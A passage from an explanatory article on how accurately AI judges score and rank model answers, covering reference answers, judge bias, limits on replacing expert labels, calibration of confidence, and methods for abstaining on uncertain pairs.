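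The questions a judge gets wrong may also be harder to grade for other reasons. But a correct reference answer raised GPT-4o's kappa on those questions from 0.30 to 0.83, so the main problem was probably that it didn't know the answer. Its own wrong answer lowered kappa from 0.30 to 0.16. A judge that relies on a mistaken solution tends to prefer a response with the same mistake.

Correctness is the most important quality of a reference. On questions GPT-4o answered correctly, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's expert-checked answers as references. It was 0.46 without a reference and only 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. References can also be wrong by accident. Of the 40 answers GPT-4 originally supplied for the MT-Bench questions, 15 were incorrect or had faulty reasoning. A model can therefore write the references,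 as long as someone checks them.

The models in this study are old, and current ones could answer many more of these questions. The difficulty remains for questions that current models can't answer, which are often the ones people most want help with.

### How can a ranking be right when many verdicts are wrong?

A scorer that makes many mistakes can still rank systems correctly, because random mistakes average out over many questions. Suppose system X gives the better answer to 60% of questions and system Y to the other 40%. A scorer that is right on 70% of pairs, whichever system is better, picks X on an average of 54% of questions (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). With 100 questions, there is about a one in four chance that it picks Y at least as often as X. With 1,000 questions, the chance is less than 1%, although the scorer is wrong on about 300 questions.

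*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) tests whether this works in practice, using five benchmarks with known answers: MMLU Pro and GPQA Diamond (hard academic questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Between 10 and 27 models answered each benchmark. Remeli and Hardt removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that the judge saw free-form answers.

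A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, then compared pairs of answers without access to the correct solution and picked the one it rated more likely to be right. It made between about 5,000 and 115,000 choices per benchmark. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry method to turn these choices into a ranking of the models that gave the answers, and compared it with the ranking by accuracy.

On four of the benchmarks, the two rankings put 91% to 94% of model pairs in the same order, even though correctness could not decide about 58% of the answer pairs, which contained two correct or two incorrect answers. A ranking based only on those answer pairs still had a Kendall's tau of 0.68 with the accuracy ranking, compared with 0.80 for all pairs.

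One reason is that inaccurate models often repeated themselves after their final answer, and the judge preferred answers without this repetition. To test whether the repetition caused the preference, Remeli and Hardt added it to one answer in each of 500 pairs. Before this change, a stronger judge, o3, preferred the first answer 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when they added the repetition to the first answer and rose to 81% when they added it to the second. The repetition had no clear effect when exactly one answer was correct. This preference happened to help the ranking, but it would have hurt an accurate model that repeated itself.

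SimpleQA was the exception. The judge could answer only 4.9% of the questions, and it put a fifth of the model pairs in the wrong order when it compared answers and 38% when it graded them one at a time. Another weak judge, Phi 4, produced a ranking from comparisons that was only slightly better than chance, with a tau of 0.16, compared with 0.82 for o3. Comparison wasn't always the better format for a weak judge. On SimpleQA, Gemma 3 27B reached a tau of 0.24 with comparisons and 0.67 with separate grades. When grading separately, it marked 91% of attempted answers as correct, but the few it rejected came mostly from the weakest models.

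These results are compatible with those of Krumdick and colleagues. A judge that agrees with experts on 65% of the pairs it can't solve is unreliable for any one pair, but averaging thousands of its verdicts can produce a good ranking. Averaging doesn't help when a judge does no better than chance, like Phi 4 on the questions it had got wrong.

The models were also fairly easy to separate, because Remeli and Hardt left out models whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. Restoring them on GSM8K lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82. The study doesn't show whether rankings remain reliable if developers train models to win comparisons. All its questions have known answers, so we can't assume its results hold for interestingness.

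Averaging over many questions doesn't remove errors that favour one system. Suppose the scorer in the earlier example is biased towards Y's formatting and picks Y on a random fifth of the questions, whatever the content. X's share of wins falls from 54% to 43%, so Y ranks first, and adding more questions only makes the wrong result look more certain. The scorer's accuracy on single pairs, however, drops only from 70% to 64%. A bias that affects every system equally would leave the order unchanged.

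Adding more judges doesn't help if they share the bias. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weak members probably lowered the panel's score too, but for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

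A judge's bias can also depend on how similar it is to the model it scores. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a judge model's answers as the answer key for other models. Models weaker than the judge scored too high because they gained credit for repeating its mistakes, and stronger ones scored too low because they lost credit for avoiding them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

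Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a weak oracle can even reverse a ranking. Suppose an oracle is right on 80 of 100 pairs, and scorers P and Q are also right on those 80. On the other 20, P is right on 10 and Q on 15, so their accuracies are 90% and 95%. But P matches the oracle on 90 pairs and Q on only 85, so choosing the scorer with the higher agreement would mean choosing the less accurate one.

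### How many expert labels can a scorer save?

Researchers usually correct for a scorer's bias by having experts label a random sample of the items it judged. They then subtract the scorer's average error on that sample from its overall result. This removes the bias on average, but the error estimate is noisy if the sample is small.

Dorner and colleagues calculated how much a judge's verdicts can reduce the number of expert labels needed to estimate how often a model succeeds, for example how often it answers correctly. If the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds, then no unbiased method can improve the estimate more than doubling the number of expert labels would. With 500 expert labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the estimate is at best as precise as one from 1,000 expert labels alone.

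A good model makes few errors for the judge to find, which limits how much the judge can reduce the need for expert labels. Suppose both model and judge are right 90% of the time. Of 100 answers, 10 are wrong, and the judge flags 9 of them. It also flags 9 of the 90 correct answers, so half of the answers it flags are correct. The judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Here r² is about 0.39, so 100 expert labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as at most about 160 expert labels alone.

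The limit of two doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task, or when a strong judge evaluates a weak model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit is four. The proof also assumes that experts label a simple random sample of items, and more elaborate sampling can do somewhat better.

When two systems are evenly matched and the judge is equally reliable whichever one wins, the limit from the same formula depends only on agreement. The correlation r is then 2 × agreement − 1, so the judge can more than double the value of the expert labels only if it agrees with the experts on more than about 85% of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with experts on about 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, and Dorner and colleagues found that using it as the judge there reduced the number of expert labels needed by close to a factor of two for some models, but never by a full factor of two.

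High agreement alone isn't enough to justify replacing the expert labels with an automated judge. A judge that agrees with the true verdicts 85% of the time can still make a model's score up to 15 points too high or too low. In the worst case, it overrates one model by 15 points and underrates another by 15, so it is certain to order them correctly only if their true scores are more than 30 points apart. Actual errors are usually smaller, but the agreement rate doesn't show how large they are.

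### What can accuracy mean for a subjective criterion?

All these calculations assume that one item in each pair is better. That may not be true when the question is which of two proposals is more interesting. In that case, a study can report how often a scorer agrees with particular people, but not how accurate it is. Kim and colleagues faced this problem when they compared models' and people's ratings of how well résumés fitted jobs. They treated the human ratings as the truth, but noted that such judgements are subjective.

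This position allows for differences in taste, but some verdicts can still be better than others. Some of the disagreements in TASTE came from misread proposals. Someone who finds an idea dull because they misread it has made a mistake, even if there is no final answer about which idea is more interesting. Researchers can therefore check whether a scorer has read the items correctly and has the relevant facts, without claiming to know the right verdict.

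Accuracy can also mean matching the view of most qualified people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used human ratings as its standard because most of its questions had no reference answer. Under this definition, an individual expert is a fallible oracle for the majority view, and the first formula in this section applies. Suppose 70% of experts hold the majority view on every pair, and a scorer agrees with randomly chosen experts 62% of the time. The scorer then matches the majority view on 80% of pairs, because 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The true figure is probably lower, since real majorities vary in size and scorers tend to do better on pairs where people mostly agree.

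Researchers can measure the majority view more precisely by asking more people, and it suits decisions that should reflect a shared standard. But it depends on who counts as qualified, and a majority can share a factual mistake. Treating it as the standard also makes any unpopular judgement wrong by definition, so a scorer that rated a good idea highly before most experts did would count as inaccurate until they changed their minds.

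Comparing the scorer with a later outcome avoids that problem. If "more important" means "more cited after ten years", every pair without a tie eventually has a right answer, and a scorer can be more accurate than the experts. The citation predictor of Tong and colleagues is accurate in this sense, but that does not necessarily make it an accurate measure of importance. Measured accuracy also depends on which outcome is chosen. In the photograph study, GPT-4o matched the number of comments more often than the number of views.

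Outcomes also depend partly on luck, so even the best possible forecast will sometimes be wrong. And a scorer can influence the outcomes used to test it. If a funder follows the scorer's preferences, the preferred proposals get money, staff and attention, and may earn more citations for that reason alone. A fair test would record the preferences without showing them to anyone who decides what gets funded.

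## Does agreement show that a scorer's confidence can be trusted?

A funder who can afford expert review for only some pairs of proposals needs to know which of the scorer's preferences are most likely to be wrong. Pairwise agreement doesn't help with this, because it ignores the size of the margin between the two scores. A scorer that rates two proposals 7.1 and 7.0 gets the same credit for matching the oracle as one that rates them 9 and 2.

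A scorer is calibrated if the probabilities behind its preferences match how often the oracle prefers the same items. For example, across all pairs where the scorer gives an item a 70% chance of being preferred, the oracle prefers that item 70% of the time.

Suppose two scorers each match the oracle on 75% of pairs, but one always gives its pick a 99% chance and the other always gives its pick a 75% chance. Their agreement is the same, but only the second is calibrated. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, separates them. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability the scorer gives its pick, and y is 1 if the oracle prefers that pick and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a scorer that always states 50% gets 0.25.

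- Always 99%: 0.75 × 0.01² + 0.25 × 0.99² = 0.245
- Always 75%: 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875

By this measure, the first scorer is hardly better than one that never commits itself.

Calibration alone doesn't make probabilities useful, however. A third scorer might state 95% confidence on half of the pairs and 55% on the other half, and match the oracle at exactly those rates.

| Scorer | Agreement | Calibration error | Brier score |
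|---|---|---|---|
| Always 99% | 75% | 0.24 | 0.245 |
| Always 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 95% on half, 55% on half | 75% | 0 | 0.1475 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. Researchers usually sort pairs into bands by stated probability, measure the gap in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of pairs. The second and third scorers both have a calibration error of zero, but only the third helps the funder. Nine tenths of its disagreements with the oracle are in the half of pairs with a stated probability of 55%, so the funder can send that half to experts.

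### Low agreement, good calibration

On subjective criteria, a well-calibrated scorer can still have low agreement. On pairs where experts split 70 to 30, a perfectly calibrated scorer gives 70% confidence every time, but it agrees with a randomly chosen expert only 70% of the time, the highest rate possible on those pairs. High agreement can also occur with poor calibration on a testable criterion, where a scorer might match the answer key on 90% of pairs while giving 99% confidence.

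A stated probability also needs a clearly defined event. A scorer that gives 70% for these pairs is calibrated for the preference of one random expert but underconfident for the majority preference of a panel of three, which favours the more popular item 78% of the time. If the experts share a mistaken belief, a scorer calibrated for either event may still be badly wrong about which item is better.

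### Turning margins into probabilities

A scorer that rates items from 1 to 10 gives margins, not probabilities. A small sample of pairs with oracle labels can convert one into the other. The usual method is a logistic curve:

probability that the oracle prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × margin))

A margin of zero gives a probability of 50%, and the slope β determines how quickly the probability rises as A's lead grows. Fitting sets β to the value that makes the oracle's choices most probable. Any positive β leaves the sign of every preference unchanged, so fitting can greatly improve calibration without changing agreement.

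In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) fitted such curves for eight language models that judged pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. Each model scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, in both orders, and the margin was the average difference between the two answers' scores. With ties excluded, the models agreed with people on 53% of pairs with the smallest margins and on 85% of pairs with margins above four points.

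The same margin meant different things for different models. The fitted slope was 0.36 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.60 for Qwen3.5-27B, so a two-point lead implies a 67% chance of winning the human vote for the first model and 77% for the second. For Qwen3-32B, the best calibrated of the eight, a two-point lead implies a 73% chance at the fitted slope of 0.50, compared with 88% at a slope of 1. Fitting reduced this model's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03.

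Better probabilities also improved the ratings of the chatbots. When Kargi and Salinas counted each preference as a full win, a score of 9 against 8 counted as much as 8 against 2, and the Elo ratings exaggerated the gaps between strong and weak chatbots. Using the fitted probabilities instead reduced the average error against human-based ratings from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points. The order of the chatbots hardly changed, so checking only the ranking would not have revealed the problem.

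Isotonic regression, an alternative to the logistic curve, assumes only that a larger margin never lowers the probability. It produces a step function instead of a smooth curve. This suits a scorer whose margins stop mattering beyond, say, three points, but with few labels the steps can fit noise.

### Estimating how often one system beats another

Sood uses fitted probabilities to estimate a win rate, the share of prompts on which the oracle would prefer system A's answer to system B's, counting ties as half:

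1. The scorer rates both systems' answers to every prompt, which gives one margin per prompt.
2. The oracle judges a small separate sample of pairs, and a logistic or isotonic fit turns margins into probabilities.
3. The estimated win rate is the average of the fitted probabilities over all prompts.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the fitted slope is 4.26, and A's margins on four prompts are 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.1. A's probabilities of winning are then 78%, 60%, 50% and 40%, so its estimated win rate is 57%. Counting signs would give two wins, a tie and a loss, or 62.5% if the tie counts as half a win. This figure is higher because counting signs treats the 0.3 lead as a certain win, while the fitted slope gives it a 78% chance.

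The estimate is right on average if the fitted curve gives the oracle's true preference rate at each margin for the prompts and systems being evaluated, which is a strong assumption. A new system might write polished but mistaken answers that earn the same margins as good ones, and a curve fitted to older systems would overrate it. Sood suggests letting the curve depend on topic or length as well as on the margin. The logistic curve also assumes that swapping the two answers only reverses the sign of the margin. This always holds when the scorer rates each answer alone, but fails for a judge with position bias. The confidence interval must also include uncertainty about the curve, which can be estimated by refitting it repeatedly with a different part of the labelled sample left out each time.

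Sood argues that scorers are better at comparing than at measuring, and illustrates this with 480 answers that GPT-4.1-nano had scored and GPT-5 had labelled. The two models' scores correlated at only 0.390. Yet when GPT-4.1-nano gave two answers different scores, it scored the one GPT-5 preferred higher in 73.6% of pairs.

The agreement rate looks better than the correlation mostly because it leaves out ties. GPT-4.1-nano gave 61% of the answers the same score, 0.85, so many pairs were tied. If each tie counts as half a match, agreement drops to 64.1%. By the rough formula from earlier sections, a correlation of 0.390 corresponds to ordering about 63% of pairs correctly, so the two measures describe nearly the same performance. The logistic curve had a Brier score of 0.223 on these pairs, modestly better than the 0.25 from always stating 50%.

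A second result, 84.6% agreement on answers to the same prompt, is closer to what the win-rate estimate requires. But it comes from only 26 untied pairs out of 49, and its 95% interval runs from 67% to 94%. In 18 of the 26, one answer came from a system that was deliberately unhelpful. GPT-4.1-nano got all 18 of these right and four of the other eight, so the result mainly shows that the model can recognise a deliberately bad answer.

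### Why each criterion needs its own fit

Suppose the oracle agrees with a one-point lead 80% of the time on feasibility and 60% on interestingness. A single curve fitted to equal numbers of pairs from each criterion would give 70% for every one-point lead. It would pass a test on the pooled pairs, because the oracle agrees on 70% of them. But the probability would be ten percentage points too low for feasibility and ten too high for interestingness. Pooling can hide this error, so the test, like the curve, has to be separate for each criterion.

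Evidence from document search shows how much the meaning of a score can vary. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model compared documents found for the same search query and answered five yes-or-no questions about each one. The chance of a "yes" rose with a document's score from the comparisons, but the slope was 1.17 for whether the document was on topic and 0.69 for whether it treated the topic in depth.

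Queries differed even more than criteria. The factor for converting a lead to a common scale varied about threefold between queries, so the same lead could mean a large difference in relevance for one query and a small one for another. The calibration error was 0.371 when each query's scale was ignored and 0.017 with the full fit. The reference in this test was the same model's answers, so the result shows only that the model's two kinds of judgement are consistent with each other. Against grades from 46 human annotators, the error of the fitted probabilities was 0.054, which is still low.

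Fitting each criterion separately requires more labels. A fairly small sample is enough to estimate one slope, but checking the result takes a larger one. Checking five criteria, with five bands of 100 pairs for each, takes 2,500 labelled pairs, and the observed frequency in each band would still be uncertain by up to about ten points. The pairs used for checking must also be different from those used for fitting. Kargi and Salinas averaged their six criteria before fitting, so their slopes can't show whether a lead in factuality means more than a lead in clarity.

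### Can the model report its own confidence?

A language model that compares two items can supply a probability directly. This can be the probability it assigns to the label "A" or "B" when it generates its verdict, or a number it outputs when prompted for its confidence.

In *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), label probabilities and stated confidence gave very different results for the same verdicts. Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, matched people on 73.1% of MT-Bench pairs. Its stated confidence had a lower calibration error than its label probabilities (0.146 compared with 0.239) but was almost useless for finding mistakes. The AUROC, here the chance that a correct verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.497 for stated confidence and 0.658 for label probabilities. The AUROC of stated confidence was also close to 0.5 for the three larger models in the study and on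 two other datasets. A model that reports roughly the same confidence every time can have a modest calibration error even though its confidence doesn't help identify which verdicts to check.

Landesberg got more useful numbers by asking the judge a different question, the probability that answer A was better than answer B. Over 490 pairs, the average gap between stated and observed rates was 0.12, compared with 0.27 for label probabilities. A won 76% of the time when the judge's stated probability averaged 88%, and 12% of the time when it averaged 17%. The judge was much less reliable in the middle of the scale, where A won only 46% of the pairs it had given about 69%. The two studies used different models and datasets, so the wording may not fully explain the smaller gap.

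Position bias can also produce false confidence. If a judge gives A a 95% chance when A comes first and 15% when A comes second, either estimate alone looks confident. Badshah and colleagues average the two, which gives 55% and correctly marks the pair as doubtful. For Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, averaging raised AUROC from 0.704 to 0.777 and reduced calibration error from 0.234 to 0.174, while agreement with people rose by only 1.4 points.

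### Training a judge to predict the split

All these methods adjust or reinterpret the output of a model that learned to pick winners. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, instead trained judges to predict what share of a population would prefer each answer. If people split 70 to 30 over a pair, the judge should predict 70% for the more popular answer rather than just pick it.

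They tried two training sets with the same total number of labels. One had 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, and the model learned to reproduce the observed share. The other had 50,000 prompts with one label each, and the model received a reward of 1 − (p − y)², which is one minus its Brier score on that pair.

Single labels are enough because, over many similar pairs, a model gets the best average Brier score by stating the share of people who prefer A, even though it is never shown that share. If 70% prefer A, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, where lower is better. Stating 50% gives 0.25, and stating 99% gives about 0.29.

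The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. Temperature scaling, the third method, divides the log-odds of the model's label probabilities by a fitted constant. This is equivalent to fitting the slope of a logistic curve.

| Method | Agreement with majority | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 77.7% | 0.118 | 0.162 |
| Label probabilities | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.142 |
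| Temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| Training on ten labels per prompt | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| Training on one label per prompt, Brier reward | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.095 |

Temperature scaling did not change agreement, but it cut calibration error by more than a third, to slightly below that of the best trained model. Training on single labels gave the best Brier score because it also improved the scorer's choices. Li and colleagues attribute its advantage over training on ten labels to its larger variety of prompts, but the two training methods also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

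The main weakness is that the labels came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, so the calibration results apply to this simulated public. The researchers also tested their judges on 1,000 pairs with three human labels each, and the Gemma model trained with the Brier reward matched the majority 73.2% of the time. But for those pairs they reported agreement and related measures, not calibration. The study therefore shows that a judge can learn to predict a spread of preferences, but not whether it learned the spread among people.

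### Does confidence show where people disagree?

A small study with human judges suggests that a model's confidence can be low on the same comparisons that people are unsure about. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026), a GPT-6 model played students with described preferences and chose between two tutors' answers. It made each comparison 16 times, with the order and labels varied, and the researchers turned its choices into a probability capped at 90%. Two of the researchers then made the same 204 comparisons without seeing the model's choices.

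| Model's probability for its favourite | Comparisons | Average probability | Researchers chose the favourite | Researchers agreed with each other | Agreement expected from the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 38 | 59% | 62% | 55% | 52% |
| 70% to 90% | 78 | 80% | 66% | 63% | 68% |
| 90% (maximum) | 88 | 90% | 85% | 82% | 82% |

The last column applies the earlier formula for two random experts to the model's probability. The researchers' agreement with each other rose from 55% to 82%, close to what the probabilities implied. The researchers were also divided on the pairs where the model was unsure, so its uncertainty came at least partly from the pairs themselves and not only from its own limitations.

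The middle row is less encouraging. The model gave the answer it scored higher an average chance of 80%, but the researchers chose that answer only 66% of the time. If every pair in this row had split the researchers 66 to 34, they would have agreed with each other about 55% of the time, and they agreed more often than that. On some of these pairs, both researchers probably preferred the answer that the model scored lower. Those would be mistakes by the model rather than cases where people's preferences are divided, although 78 comparisons are too few to be sure.

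Only two people made the human choices, and one of them had written the student profiles. Neither was a student of the kind described. The comparisons came from 51 combinations of student and question, so they are not fully independent.

The pattern was weaker in *PriorProof* (Somani, 2026), where a formula scores how unusual a mathematical proof is by comparing the results the proof uses with those in earlier proofs of similar theorems. Three mathematicians judged which proof in each of 76 pairs took the less standard route, and the formula matched their majority on 53 pairs, or 70%. Somani sorted the pairs into four groups of 19 by the gap between the two proofs' scores. From the smallest gaps to the largest, the formula matched the majority on 12, 11, 14 and 16 pairs.

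Agreement was highest where the gap was largest, but it didn't rise steadily. The last group had only four more agreeing pairs than the first, and their 95% intervals (41% to 81% for the first, 62% to 95% for the last) overlap widely. A user could reasonably look first at pairs with large gaps, but 76 pairs are too few to estimate the probability of agreement at any particular gap.

### Abstaining on uncertain pairs

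If a scorer agrees with human judges more often when it is more confident, it can judge only the pairs on which it is confident and leave the rest to them. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to do this with a guaranteed level of agreement with human judgements. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement on the pairs the scorer judges, and provides a few hundred human-labelled pairs.

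The method starts with a strict confidence threshold and counts how often the scorer disagrees with people on the pairs above it. From this count, it calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the limit exceeds the allowed 10%. The method uses an upper limit because a small sample can, by chance, show less disagreement than the true rate. If the scorer disagrees with people on 10 of 100 accepted pairs, the observed disagreement rate is exactly 10%, but at 90% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 15%, so the method would reject that threshold.

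Jung and colleagues also needed a better measure of confidence, because GPT-4's probabilities greatly overstated its agreement with people. They prompted the model several times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaged the probabilities. On one dataset this reduced GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095, while its agreement rose only from 72.4% to 73.4%. They let cheap models judge first and passed a pair to a stronger model only when the cheaper one was unsure.

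GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of Chatbot Arena pairs when it judged all of them. With a target of 85% agreement, the new method judged 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the promised 90%. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from the observed agreement alone, without the upper limit, met the target in only 54% of splits.

When a scorer abstains on some pairs, the results describe only the rest. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels per pair and found that an average of 90% of people sided with the majority on the pairs that the method judged, compared with 82% on those it left out. Leaving out the more disputed pairs is desirable if people then judge them. If nobody does, the evaluation mostly covers the less disputed pairs, much like a benchmark that keeps only clear differences. If experts split 70 to 30 on every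 pair, no confidence threshold can achieve 80% agreement with a random expert, so a scorer with that target should abstain on every pair.

Weak scorers meet the guarantee by judging fewer pairs. Badshah and colleagues developed a related method that keeps the error rate below the target on average across possible labelled samples, rather than with high probability for the particular sample used. With an allowed error of 10% on MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-70B judged 54% of pairs under this method and Qwen2.5-7B judged 25%. With an allowed error of 5%, Qwen2.5-7B judged fewer than 2%.

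Both guarantees hold only if the labelled pairs and future pairs are like random draws from the same pool. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by taking the labelled pairs from one group of chatbots and the new pairs from another, and the method still met its targets more than 90% of the time. A change from published papers to machine-generated ideas, or from feasibility to interestingness, could be much larger, and guarantees based on the original labels would then no longer apply.

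Even without such a change, the guarantee applies only to the average over accepted pairs. Suppose four fifths of the accepted pairs are about biology and the rest are about social science. A scorer that agrees with experts on 95% of the biology pairs can meet a 90% target while agreeing on only 70% of the social science pairs. A funder who relies on the scorer in both fields needs labelled pairs from each field and a separate threshold for each.
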